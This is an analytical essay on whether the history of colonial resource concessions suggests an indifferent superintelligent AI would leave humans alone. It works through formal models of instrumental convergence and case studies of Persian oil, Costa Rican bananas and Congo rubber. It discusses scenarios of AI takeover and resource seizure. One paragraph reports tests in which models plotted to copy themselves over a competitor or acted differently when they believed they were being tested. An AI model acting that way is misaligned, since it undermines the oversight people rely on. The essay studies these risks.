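# Does the history of resource concessions suggest that an indifferent AI would leave humans alone?

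## What is the comparison between resource concessions and an indifferent AI?

A resource concession is a contract in which a state grants a company the right to extract resources or use land for a set period, usually in return for payments. Foreign companies have run oil fields, mines, and rubber and banana plantations under these contracts, often in countries much poorer than their own. Many of them ran one area of a country and took little part in governing the rest. Some people expect a very capable AI with no interest in humans to behave roughly like this, taking the materials and energy it needs and otherwise ignoring us. Others expect such an AI to kill everyone, because people and everything they live on are made of matter and energy it could use for other things. Whether the history of concessions supports the more hopeful view depends on why companies left people alone in the places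 where they did.

### Concessions, enclaves and hosts

In a hypothetical but typical concession, a mining company leases a stretch of hills from a government for sixty years. It builds a port to export the ore, a railway from the mine to the port, and a fenced town for its engineers. It pays the government a royalty on every ton, hires some laborers, and buys a few supplies nearby but imports the rest. Two hundred kilometers from the railway, farmers plant the same crops as before and may never meet anyone who works for the company.

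The mine, town, railway and port together form an enclave, the area that a concession company actually occupies and runs, with few economic ties to the country around it. *Encore for the Enclave* (Phelps, Atienza and Arias, 2015), a study of mining in Chile, defines an enclave as a bounded territory that depends on one or a few large firms, specializes heavily in one activity, and has only weak links with the local economy, which the firms use mainly to obtain "some local factors of production" such as land and labor. The concession itself is a contract, and it can cover far more land than the company ever occupies.

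Economists who wrote about enclaves in the 1960s and 1970s mostly criticized them. An ordinary industrial district buys from local suppliers, trains workers who later take their skills to other firms, and attracts shops and housing. An enclave does little of this, in large part because a single company, often a multinational, handles so much of the business internally. Phelps and colleagues accept that an enclave can grow fast, earn foreign currency and leave its surroundings better off for some years, but they doubt that the gains last. Often the main remaining tie is the tax the company pays, and *Extractive industries*, a 2024 working paper from the United Nations University, criticizes governments for valuing their enclaves chiefly as sources of revenue. For people who hope to be left alone, however, weak ties are an advantage, because a company that needs little from the surrounding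 area has little reason to reorganize it.

The word "host" can refer to the country, its government, or the people living in and around the enclave, and these can fare very differently. A finance minister may be pleased with a contract under which a village loses its fields. The claim that a company left its host alone is therefore unclear unless the host is specified.

### Two predictions about an indifferent AI

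An indifferent AI is one whose goals give no weight to what happens to humans. The leave-alone scenario is the prediction that such an AI would take resources and let humans carry on living as they do. The reasoning is that the AI would need energy and computing hardware, could find plenty of both away from people, and would waste effort by fighting or managing billions of humans.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues in an appendix that it would be "short-sighted and provincial" for an artificial superintelligence (ASI, an AI far more capable than any human) to kill humans for their resources. An ASI could get its energy and hardware elsewhere, in the long run probably better in outer space. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* also expects AI to prefer outer space. The appendix adds that even selfish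 humans set aside land for conservation, but they do so because some of them value what lives there, and an indifferent AI has, by definition, no such motive. The argument about resources elsewhere still applies to an indifferent AI, and it is the one that concession history might strengthen.

The atoms argument says that an indifferent AI would use the matter, energy and space humans depend on, because they serve its goals and it has no reason to hold back. The name comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), who wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." The sentence appears in a draft chapter, dated August 31, 2006, for Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The passage is about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things from individual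 atoms and can copy itself. Yudkowsky supposed that an AI with such machinery could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goals. Living things would not survive unless the AI took their fate into account when it chose the new arrangement.

Ten years later, in an exchange that Caplan (2016) reproduces, Yudkowsky described leaving a person alive as an opportunity cost, since an AI that wants paperclips forgoes the ones it could have made from that person. But human bodies are a tiny share of the matter on Earth, and the argument is stronger when applied to the resources people need to live. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an ASI that covers the planet's surface with data centers and power plants, or captures all of the sun's light. People would die as a result even if the ASI had no use for the atoms in their bodies.

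An AI that can use our atoms won't necessarily do so. In his own draft, Yudkowsky calls the jump from what an AI could do to what it would do the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, and one of his examples is the inference that an AI able to wipe out humanity would decide to. So the atoms argument needs a premise about motive. The usual one is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources.

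### The argument from concessions

People who write about AI usually compare humans with ants, chimpanzees or horses. Ants come up in disputes over whether a much stronger party would bother to trade with a weaker one, and horses come up because their numbers collapsed once cars did their work. Chimpanzees appear in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered even though many humans care about them. This is because other humans want land and wood, and it has very little to do with malice.

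Concession companies had to deal with people who could bargain, collect payment, go on strike or close a port, none of which chimpanzees can do. The history of concessions is therefore a better guide than our treatment of animals to how a stronger party treats people, though it may be a worse guide to how a party as far above us as we are above chimpanzees would treat us.

Colonial history does turn up in writing about AI, mostly as evidence that takeovers happen. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions the concessions that Portuguese captains extracted from much larger states under the threat of naval guns, and the passage of the British East India Company from trading firm to territorial ruler. Nobody appears to have published the opposite argument, in which concessions show that a stronger outsider can take what it wants and leave most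 people be. In its strongest form it would run like this:

1. Outsiders with more money, better machinery and often more military power behind them wanted particular resources in other people's countries.
2. They could take those resources without governing most of the people there or removing them, and either course would have cost a great deal and brought in little.
3. So they left most people alone.
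4. An indifferent AI would be in the same position: stronger than its hosts, interested in resources, and without any interest in the people as such.

If all four hold, an indifferent AI would leave most people alone too. The argument's main attraction is that it does not require anyone to be kind. The mining company in the example ignores the distant farmers because they do not affect the price of ore, and it would still ignore them under worse directors.

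The weak point is the step from the second premise to the third, because the company's lack of need for the next valley does not explain why it left the valley alone. It did so because taking the valley would have meant surveyors, guards, lawsuits and perhaps a revolt, all for land with no ore in it. Let *v* be the value of a piece of land to the stronger party and *c* the cost of taking it. The stronger party leaves the land alone when *v* is less than *c*. That condition does not include how much land the party already has or how much is free elsewhere. The chimpanzee page makes the same point in reply to the leave-alone scenario. Humans could take the chimpanzees' territory and keep their own, and an AI could take both the Earth and the rest of the solar system. The page acknowledges that the AI would not give up very much by leaving humans alone, "but it wouldn't be free either".

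*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) comes closest to a formal version of the comparison. It models an AI that gives human welfare zero weight and wants zinc, which humans own. In the bleakest case, the AI is too strong to punish and gets only one chance to take anything. The humans move first and produce only enough zinc for their own use, so that there is almost nothing to steal. The AI can then pay in advance for more zinc (with payoff *E*), ignore the humans (*I*), or rob them (*s*). Thompson ranks these payoffs *E* > *I* > *s*, with robbery last because the energy and computing power it would take could earn more elsewhere. Because the zinc arrives some time after the payment, the AI multiplies *E* by a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which is lower the less patient the AI is. When β*E* is less than *I*, the AI leaves the humans alone, but they end up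 poor.

In the solution to Thompson's game, the AI leaves people alone because it wants something that they have to make first and can decline to make. Sunlight and the ground under a city already exist, so people can't withhold them by working less. Thompson's result is good evidence that indifference and great strength do not by themselves lead to robbery, but it offers little evidence about an AI that wants the land itself rather than what people produce there.

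The fourth premise faces a different objection, which Yudkowsky raised in the 2006 draft. He argued that people predict what an AI will do by imagining themselves in its place, without noticing that they do so. In an experiment he cited, Barrett and Keil (1996) gave people stories about Uncomp, a fictional superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimeter of the Earth. When people answered questions about the stories or retold them, they still gave the machine humanlike limits. Someone who pictures an AI as a company, with a head office, a product and directors who at some point have enough, could easily be doing the same. The comparison can survive this objection if it rests only on whether taking land would gain the AI more than it uses up. Thompson argues that even a misaligned AI would economize, since waste would set back whatever goal it had. An agent that economizes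 will not take land at a loss, but it remains open whether taking human land would be a loss.

Concession companies often left local people alone, and four facts about them may explain why. They were small, and a firm with one product and a few thousand workers can use only a limited part of a country. They depended on the host country for food, labor and peace along the railway. Governments could fine or expel them, and could also enforce their contracts or send troops to guard their mines. And the resources often happened to lie away from where most people lived.

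The comparison is harder to apply to an unconstrained AI, meaning an AI or group of AIs that no longer needs human work and that no human institution or rival can stop. Such an AI might not stay small, because a system that can build more of itself has no obvious size at which to stop. It might not stay distant either, because it could use sunlight, which falls on everyone's fields, as well as local deposits of ore and oil. If dependence on local labor, restraint by states, small size and distance were the main reasons *c* stayed above *v*, the historical record could be accurate and still give no reassurance about such an AI.

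### What "left alone" can mean

Even a sound argument would leave some doubt about what it had established, because people use "left alone" for at least three different outcomes.

The farmers two hundred kilometers from the track go on living as before, which is the only outcome the leave-alone scenario predicts. For the scenario to hold, that outcome must also last. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, another LessWrong essay, raises the possibility that an AI would at first leave people free in matters it cared little about and narrow that freedom later. Observers in the early years could not tell this apart from being left alone permanently.

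Another outcome is survival under someone else's control. A laborer in a company town has a house, a wage and perhaps a clinic, all on the company's terms. One of Thompson's models applies this to all of humanity. A patient AI with no rivals takes part of what humans produce and leaves them enough to keep producing. He extends the reasoning to outright enslavement, where the AI would supply food, healthcare and schooling if these raised output. Thompson counts such cases as avoiding catastrophe, which is fair in comparison with extinction, but the humans in them are not left alone. *Moral Attitudes* blurs the same distinction when it says that keeping humans happy would probably take very few of an advanced AI's resources, since an AI that keeps people happy is still managing them.

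Finally, people can die as a side effect. A mine can poison a river and sicken the village downstream without the company ever having considered the village. The If Anyone Builds It page considers an AI that would be content with a few solar systems. It would still start on Earth, and the most direct way to get those solar systems would be to use up Earth's resources and leave the planet uninhabitable. Thompson has a milder version of the same worry. He writes that a self-sufficient AI "would have little reason to steal" but might impose large external costs, meaning harms that fall on others and don't show up in its own accounts. He suggests that humanity could bribe it to do less damage, but it is unclear what humanity could offer, since he has just described an AI that does not rely on anything humans supply.

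All three outcomes can occur within a day's walk of a single mine. A country may keep its own flag, government and laws throughout a concession, but we cannot tell from that alone which outcome the people living nearest to it experienced.

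## Why would an AI that does not care about humans use what they live on?

Nate Soares has given the atoms argument in a short informal version and, with a co-author, a longer mathematical one. In the informal version, a blog post titled *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), an imagined skeptic asks why an AI would bother with the Earth when the rest of the universe has so much more energy. Soares's answer is the same as with the chimpanzees' territory: the AI can use both. On his account, the AI has a reason to use the biosphere if it contains more energy than extracting it would take.

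Using the Sun might still be enough to kill everyone, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). In the comments under the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialization would wreck the climate.

Soares adds a reason unrelated to resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious competitor to the first. He expects that the AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch everyone closely enough to prevent this. This motive has no obvious counterpart in a concession, since a mining company has no reason to expect farmers two hundred kilometers away to found a rival. But the claim about watching people is doubtful. Another commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for each human would not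 use much energy compared with what humans need to stay alive. If so, the AI could remove the threat without killing anyone, although people under permanent guard would not be left alone.

The post argues only that an AI completely indifferent to humans will use what they live on. Christiano's main objection was that killing people would gain an AI so little that even a slight preference for keeping them alive would be enough for it to spare them. Soares answered that he was not arguing about AIs with slight preferences. He agreed that predicting human extinction also requires an argument that AIs won't care about humans at all, and he declined to make that argument there.

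### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) had already turned this reasoning into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They were answering, among others, the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) that humans can live only in a thin layer of air around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into, so they will "leave the Earth, and never look back." He compared the Earth to East Africa's Rift Valley, where humans originated and which almost all of them left. But people still live there, and a population that spreads out does not usually give up the place it started from.

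The theorems are easy to prove, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected some readers to find them trivial. The model is mainly useful for showing which conditions the conclusion depends on.

In the model, the universe consists of *n* regions, and time passes in steps. At each step, every region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, and the agent picks an action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action there.

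The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. These include energy, matter, machines and techniques. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. For example, the agent's actions have no effect on a distant planet until it has obtained and used the resources needed for the trip. Each action then returns some resources to the pool, possibly more or fewer than the agent put in.

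The agent's goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Here the rule scores the final state of each region separately and adds up the scores:

*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent follows the feasible plan that ends with the highest total. It is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ is constant, meaning the region adds the same number to the total whatever happens there. If people live in such a region, that region's score is the same whether they live or die.

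An agent that is indifferent to a region may still have a use for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action *null* if it brings in no resources beyond those the agent put in. A null action in such a region achieves nothing the agent values, so the agent has a reason to act there only if doing so brings in new resources.

A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a single region in which every action returns at least the resources it uses, and at least one action returns more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and return that energy later. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with the agent's plan for the other regions if it borrows only resources that that plan leaves idle.

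Lemma 1 shows that if an agent's current plan takes nothing from a region it is indifferent to, and a compatible cheap lunch exists there, the agent can add the lunch to its plan and get the same utility. The lunch borrows only idle resources and returns all of them, so the agent has at least as many resources as before at every step and can carry out the rest of its plan unchanged. What the lunch does to the region does not affect the agent's utility. Theorem 1 follows: if a cheap lunch is compatible with an optimal plan, then some optimal plan takes resources from the region. This does not yet show that the agent will take them, because a plan that leaves the region alone may be just as good.

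Theorem 2 adds a condition that rules out the tie. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose that a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* would provide enough resources for a plan elsewhere with utility above *u*. Any plan that takes nothing from region *i* gets at most *u* elsewhere, so every optimal plan takes something from region *i*.

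Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that cares a little about region *i*. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest scores the region could receive. If the extra resources would raise utility elsewhere above *u* + Δ, every optimal plan still takes something from the region.

Tipler's point about the size of the universe does not affect this, because *u* already includes everything the agent can get from the asteroids and other stars. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone who expects an indifferent AI to ignore humans has to show that taking the resources in the human region would use more resources than it gains. They find this implausible. A square meter of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square meter holds on the order of 10⁸ joules.

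On those figures, everything growing on a piece of land contains about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on it. An AI that stayed longer than that would get more energy from the sunlight than from the plants, so people have more reason to worry about losing their farmland than about being used for their atoms. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not estimate the resources an AI would need to take the land, relying instead on the fact that humans have readily drawn a surplus from it.

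### Taking something and taking everything

The theorems show that an optimal plan includes at least one non-null action in the region, but that action can be small. A company that opens a single mine in a country and never goes near the rest has taken a non-null action in that country. If the region is the whole country, Theorem 2 can hold even if farmers in the next valley are unaffected. It implies action in that valley only if we treat the valley as its own region and find a surplus there too. The model doesn't specify the size of a region, so it makes sense to apply it plot by plot.

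The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, doubt that an AI competing for resources would stop partway. If competition gave it a reason to push humans down to subsistence, they ask whether the same reason wouldn't push them below it. It would if the last hectare were as easy to take as the first, but the last is often harder. Mines close with ore still in the ground once the next ton costs more to dig out than it sells for, and an indifferent AI would likewise stop once taking more used up more resources than it gained.

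In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, the Bit Universe, the agent has no such reason to stop. Each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disorder). At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

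People live in region *h*. If region *h* has zero weight and the other regions start with at least *m* 0s in total, every optimal plan burns all the bits in region *h* or all but one. As long as a 0 remains in a region the agent cares about, the agent can burn bits in region *h* to turn that 0 into a 1. Burning them carries no penalty, so the agent has as much reason to burn the last few bits as the first.

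Giving region *h* a positive weight does not necessarily protect it. With a low weight, the agent may still burn everything in the region, because 1s elsewhere count for more. With a higher weight, it sets many of the region's bits to 1 and burns the rest. Either way, at most one 0 remains there at the end. If the residents needed a particular mixture of 0s and 1s, they have lost it, at the higher weight partly because the agent valued their region.

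Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect real humans to fare badly for the same reason, since human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. The model does not prove that premise, as the philosopher David Thorstad objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The example does prove the narrower claim that an AI can value a place without valuing what its inhabitants need there.

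### An example with two regions

Suppose the universe has only two regions, A and B. The agent values machines in region A and nothing else, and each machine takes one unit of energy to build. The agent starts with 100 units. People live in region B, and stripping it would use 20 units of energy and yield 50.

If the agent ignores B, it builds 100 machines. Stripping B uses 20 units and yields 50, which leaves the agent with 100 − 20 + 50 = 130 units, enough for 130 machines, so it strips B. If stripping B used 60 units instead and nothing else changed, the agent would have 100 − 60 + 50 = 90 units and could build only 90 machines, ten fewer than if it ignored B, so it would leave B alone.

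| Starting energy | Cost of stripping B | Yield from B | Machines if it ignores B | Machines if it strips B | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 130 | Strips B |
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 100 | 90 | Leaves B alone |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,030 | Strips B |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 999,990 | Leaves B alone |

The agent is equally indifferent to the people in B in all four rows. In the lower two, it has ten thousand times as much energy from elsewhere, but its decision about B stays the same. That decision depends only on how yield compares with cost, which are *v* and *c* in the argument about concessions.

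These numbers illustrate Theorem 3. Suppose the agent cares about B and would give up at most 25 machines to keep it intact. If stripping B takes 20 units, the agent gains 30 machines by doing it, so it strips B anyway. It would leave B intact only if it valued B at more than 30 machines. An agent that wanted no more than 100 machines would also have no use for B, however few units stripping it took.

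Trade can change the result too. If the people in B would supply 35 units of energy, after the agent's expenses, in return for being left in place, the agent would gain more by trading than by stripping B for a net 30. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that the agent would trade in such a case and stop once force would yield more. Soares similarly remarks in his post that humans keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to reassemble a cow into something more useful. A concession is a trade of this sort, in which the company pays for access it might or might not have been able to seize.

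Machines and techniques count as resources in the model, so an agent that spent some years developing better equipment in region A might later be able to strip B using 40 units of resources instead of 60. It would then do so, and the people in B would have had no warning from its earlier behavior.

In the second row of the table, a strong and indifferent party leaves people in peace, but that row alone does not establish a general rule. Whether an AI would do the same depends on what made up the 60 units, and the history of concessions can help to settle that.

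### What the model assumes

The agent in the model optimizes perfectly, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge comes close to assuming that it knows everything, including the laws of physics. A real system might never find a plan to strip a region of its resources, but they expect that a sufficiently powerful one would carry out such a plan if it could work out how.

There is also only one agent. The people in region B don't fight, hide, bargain or sabotage the equipment, unless we write their reactions into the region as a fixed response to whatever the agent does. Acting has no downside beyond the resources it uses, and since only the final state counts, the agent loses nothing by waiting, unlike Thompson's zinc-buying AI.

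Ignoring resistance makes inhabited land look easier to take than it usually is. But resistance could add little difficulty for a very powerful AI. States deter one another because each can seriously damage the other, and Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humans could do the same to AIs vastly stronger than themselves.

The assumption that regions are independent errs in the opposite direction. A region changes only in response to what the agent does there, so smoke from region A never drifts into region B. The model cannot represent a Dyson sphere that freezes the Earth unless the Sun and the Earth belong to the same region. It therefore omits deaths from side effects that cross regions, though Soares thinks side effects are enough to kill everyone. In the row where stripping B costs 60 and yields 50, the agent has no reason to touch B, but in the real world the people there could still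 die from what it does in A.

### Objections to instrumental convergence

Benson-Tilsen and Soares presented their theorems as partial support for instrumental convergence, and most of the criticism concerns that broader claim. The critics mainly question whether real AIs would be indifferent optimizers.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power might help agents achieve many different goals, that such agents might pursue power, and that they might pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish the third claim, which predictions of catastrophe depend on. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness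 and the rule of law.

The bank survives because Thorstad cares about such things, and an indifferent AI does not care what happens to people. In his 2024 paper, which deals with the regional model directly, Thorstad calls the conditional claim "plausible, but not especially novel", and observes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He objects that the model gives no reason to expect AIs to treat us like coffee beans. The weight on the human region comes from outside the model, presumably from the AI's designers, who could make it large. They could also make the agent averse to risk, or have it ignore any action that humans would probably judge catastrophic. The Bit Universe partly answers this objection, since a large weight on the wrong feature of a region does not help its residents, but designers might choose the right feature.

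Researchers disagree about how likely designers are to get an AI's goals right. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This is fair evidence that language models understand such limits, but weaker evidence of how a far more capable system would act. Cappelen and colleagues cite less reassuring tests, in which leading models plotted to copy themselves over a competitor or behaved differently when they believed they were being tested. Those results show that AIs can have goals their makers did not intend, but not that those goals give human lives no weight.

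Thorstad's question about degree does apply to an indifferent AI, since Theorem 2 proves only that it will take something. How much it takes then depends on the resources it would have to use to get each further plot.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines what we can predict about an agent whose goals are unknown. He considers the regional model too specific to support a general claim about instrumental convergence. In his own model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. The values it places on those outcomes are random, with none favored in advance. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes. If one position extends that range further in every direction than another does, an agent with random values will almost certainly choose it.

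Real choices are rarely so clear. An example based on a construction in one of Tarsney's proofs has four possible outcomes and two kinds of power. The first lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and doesn't care which of the others happens will choose the first power, to rule that outcome out. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the others will choose the second, which gives that outcome a probability of one half instead of one third. Nobody can say which power an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power avoids this problem.

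Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more skeptical. He finds that agents with randomly selected desires have only certain biases, such as toward leaving less to chance and toward preserving their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving an AI with fewer agents to interact with. This bears on an indifferent AI because, unlike the agent in the regional model, a real AI would not know what everything is good for, and it might hesitate to destroy something it could not rebuild. But it could keep that option open with a small number of people, or perhaps with detailed records of them, and would not need to leave everyone else's land alone.

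The limits on prediction that Tarsney describes matter most for an AI that has rivals and must give something up to gain power. He thinks prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most optimizers would find such power tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or seeking it required a very large sacrifice. An unconstrained AI would already be close to having such a chance.

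Tarsney leaves open how often one agent's gain in power is another's loss. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order, and none of them loses by it. Land and sunlight are harder to share, because light that a solar panel absorbs never reaches the wheat underneath.

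## Were people in and around concessions left alone?

The argument from concessions holds only if companies took what they wanted and left most people alone. Oil in Persia, bananas in Costa Rica and wild rubber in the Congo make a good test, because the companies there had different needs and left very different records. A concession can cover far more land than the company occupies, so both the area the government granted and the area the company used matter in each case.

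### Oil in Persia

In May 1901, Mozaffar ad-Din Shah of Persia (now Iran) signed a sixty-year contract with William Knox D'Arcy, a British investor. It gave D'Arcy the exclusive right to look for, extract and sell oil, natural gas, asphalt and ozokerite (a mineral wax) everywhere except five northern provinces, which the shah left out to avoid provoking Russia. In return, the Persian government would get £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16 percent of annual net profits.

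The grant covered about 480,000 square miles (1.24 million square kilometers), three-quarters of the country. D'Arcy's drillers gave up on their first site, near the Ottoman border. They had nearly run out of money when they struck oil in commercial quantities in 1908 at Masjed Soleiman, in the southwest. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company took over the concession in 1909 and built a pipeline a little over 200 kilometers long from the oilfield to a refinery at Abadan, near the head of the Persian Gulf.

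If we count a strip one kilometer wide along the whole pipeline and allow 300 square kilometers for the oilfield, the refinery and their towns, the total is about 500 square kilometers, or 0.03 percent of Persia. The company later opened other fields, but even ten times as much land would have been only 0.3 percent.

This gap between the area granted and the area used is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. D'Arcy's exclusive right kept rival oil companies from drilling near Isfahan or Kerman, but it gave him no authority over the people who farmed there and no claim on their harvests. The company had also never had much use for most of the land. When it negotiated a replacement for the concession in 1933, it settled for 100,000 square miles of its own choosing, about a fifth of the original.

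Where the company did need land, the 1901 contract favored people who grew crops. D'Arcy could have uncultivated state land for free, but he had to pay the local price for cultivated state land and get the owner's consent for private land. Holy places were off limits. But people also used land without crops. Masjed Soleiman lay in the winter pastures of the Bakhtiari, who moved their herds between the mountains and the lowlands every year.

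Life changed most at Abadan, an island of date groves and small villages that grew into a city of more than 200,000 people by the mid-1950s. British managers lived in bungalows with gardens. In the years before Iran nationalized the industry in 1951, many Iranian laborers lived without running water or electricity in a shanty settlement called Paper City.

### Bananas in Costa Rica

The United Fruit Company, a Boston company, held a larger share of a much smaller country, Costa Rica. Its holdings there began with a land grant to Minor Keith, an American contractor who agreed in 1884 to complete a railroad from the capital to the Caribbean coast. Keith planted bananas beside the track to feed his workers, then tried exporting them. This led to the founding of United Fruit in 1899, and the company grew bananas in Costa Rica until 1984.

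Méndez and Van Patten (2022) measured how the company affected living standards in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*. In an earlier draft (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2019), they put Keith's grant at 3,333 square kilometers, about 6.5 percent of Costa Rica. In another draft (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020), they estimated that the company held about 8.5 percent of the country.

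At any one time, the company farmed only a small part of this. A typical farm covered 324 hectares and needed about 150 permanent workers. United Fruit employed an average of 3.5 percent of the national labor force between 1946 and 1976, according to the *Supplement to "Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development"* (Méndez and Van Patten 2022). Costa Rica had about 270,000 workers in 1950, so that share would be roughly 9,500 people, enough for 63 farms covering about 200 square kilometers. The estimate is crude, since the share varied from year to year and some employees worked on the railroad or the docks. But even twice that area would be less than a tenth of the company's land and less than 1 percent of the country.

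Costa Rica's Caribbean coast was almost empty when Keith arrived. The 1864 census counted 545 people there, or 0.45 percent of the country's population. The company therefore had few residents to remove, and we can't tell from this case how it would have treated a larger population. The early project did the most harm to workers from elsewhere, about five thousand of whom died building the railroad.

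United Fruit required its plantation workers to live on its land, where it was the only employer. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten cite a historian's description of residents who were born in the company's hospital, went to its school, bought their clothes at its store and hoped to be carried to their burial in its railroad's funeral car. The services were good by the standards of the time. Between 1947 and 1963, the company spent 23 percent more per pupil on its primary schools than the government did on public ones.

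People just outside the plantations got little of this. The company's doctors worried about malaria and wanted to stop workers from traveling to nearby villages. Outsiders could use the hospitals but paid high fees. From 1907 to 1917, the hospitals spent more than twice as much on each employee or family member as on each outside patient. The company came fairly close to leaving these neighbors alone, and they ended up poorer as a result.

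### The United Fruit border study

Companies pick good land, so if former plantations are richer than other places today, the reason could be the soil or a nearby port rather than anything the company did. Méndez and Van Patten therefore looked for a stretch of border that had been drawn without regard to land quality.

United Fruit and the Costa Rican government disagreed about the limits of the company's concession on the Caribbean coast. In 1904 the legislature settled the matter by declaring a disputed area north of the Reventazón River to be state property and banning its sale back to the company. Because expropriation was expensive, officials assigned each plot that straddled the river entirely to one side or the other, so the border follows the river only approximately. Elevation, slope and temperature are about the same on both sides within five kilometers of the border.

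The method is a geographic regression discontinuity design. Living standards may change gradually across a region for many reasons, so the researchers allow for gradual change with latitude and longitude and then measure whether outcomes jump at the border. In its simplest form:

outcome = *γ* × (1 if inside the concession, 0 if outside) + a smooth function of location + other controls

The coefficient *γ* is the size of the jump. If nothing else changes abruptly at the border, it estimates the effect of having been inside.

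The 2020 draft uses census records from 1973, 1984, 2000 and 2011 for 8,786 households within five kilometers of the border. It classifies a household as poor if at least one of its basic needs in housing, sanitation, education or consumption is unmet. Over the whole period, households on former company land were 12.4 percentage points less likely to be poor, in a sample where 48 percent were poor. About 56 percent of the gap closed between 1973 and 2011, so some of the advantage remained 27 years after the company left.

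In one of several checks in the published supplement, Méndez and Van Patten pretended that the border lay two or four kilometers from its true position, and the jump in poverty nearly vanished. In another, they added other stretches of border where the geography matched, for a total of 13,850 households. The difference was then 10.3 points, and it hardly narrowed over time.

Most of the censuses recorded no incomes, so the researchers based their poverty measure on household consumption, which they inferred partly from the earners' schooling. Company schools could therefore have improved the consumption score without making anyone richer. Satellite images, which do not depend on schooling, show that the former plantations are 21 percent brighter at night. That would correspond to about 6 percent more output under a standard conversion.

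The comparison is between people on company land and people a few kilometers away under an unusually capable government, so it doesn't show how either group would have lived if United Fruit had never come. The people with the better houses and schools were not left alone, because the company organized their lives.

### Rubber in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo Free State, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as a personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1891 and 1892 he declared its lands and raw materials to be state property. The recent invention of the pneumatic tire had sharply increased demand for rubber. In 1892 Leopold granted the two largest rubber concessions to the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company (Abir) and Anversoise. He held a majority stake in both companies.

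Europeans knew little about the interior, so the contracts defined the concessions by river basins. Lowes and Montero (2021), in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, divide the region into squares of 20 by 20 kilometers. Of the squares within 100 kilometers of the borders, 349 lie inside the two concessions. These squares cover about 140,000 square kilometers, or 6 percent of the present country.

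The companies' buildings took up almost none of this land, and a collection post had only one or two European agents. But the rubber came from wild vines scattered through the forest, and the companies made the villagers walk to them to collect it. The companies therefore used far more land than they occupied, including the land where people lived, and the work took most of the villagers' time.

Agents counted the adult men in the villages around each post and used the count to set quotas, usually about four kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks. As the nearby vines ran out, the men's trips to collect rubber grew longer. In one district, men spent about ten days of every fourteen in the forest. Their villages also had to supply the posts with food.

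Each new post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and the companies stationed another 65 to 100 armed men in the surrounding villages. They recruited most of these men from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to use violence against the villagers. When a villager failed to meet his quota, sentries might whip, imprison or kill him, or hold his family hostage until he delivered the rubber. The companies required a severed human hand for every bullet fired, as proof that the sentries had not wasted ammunition. Chiefs were responsible for whole villages, and in July 1902 agents around a single post had 44 chiefs in prison.

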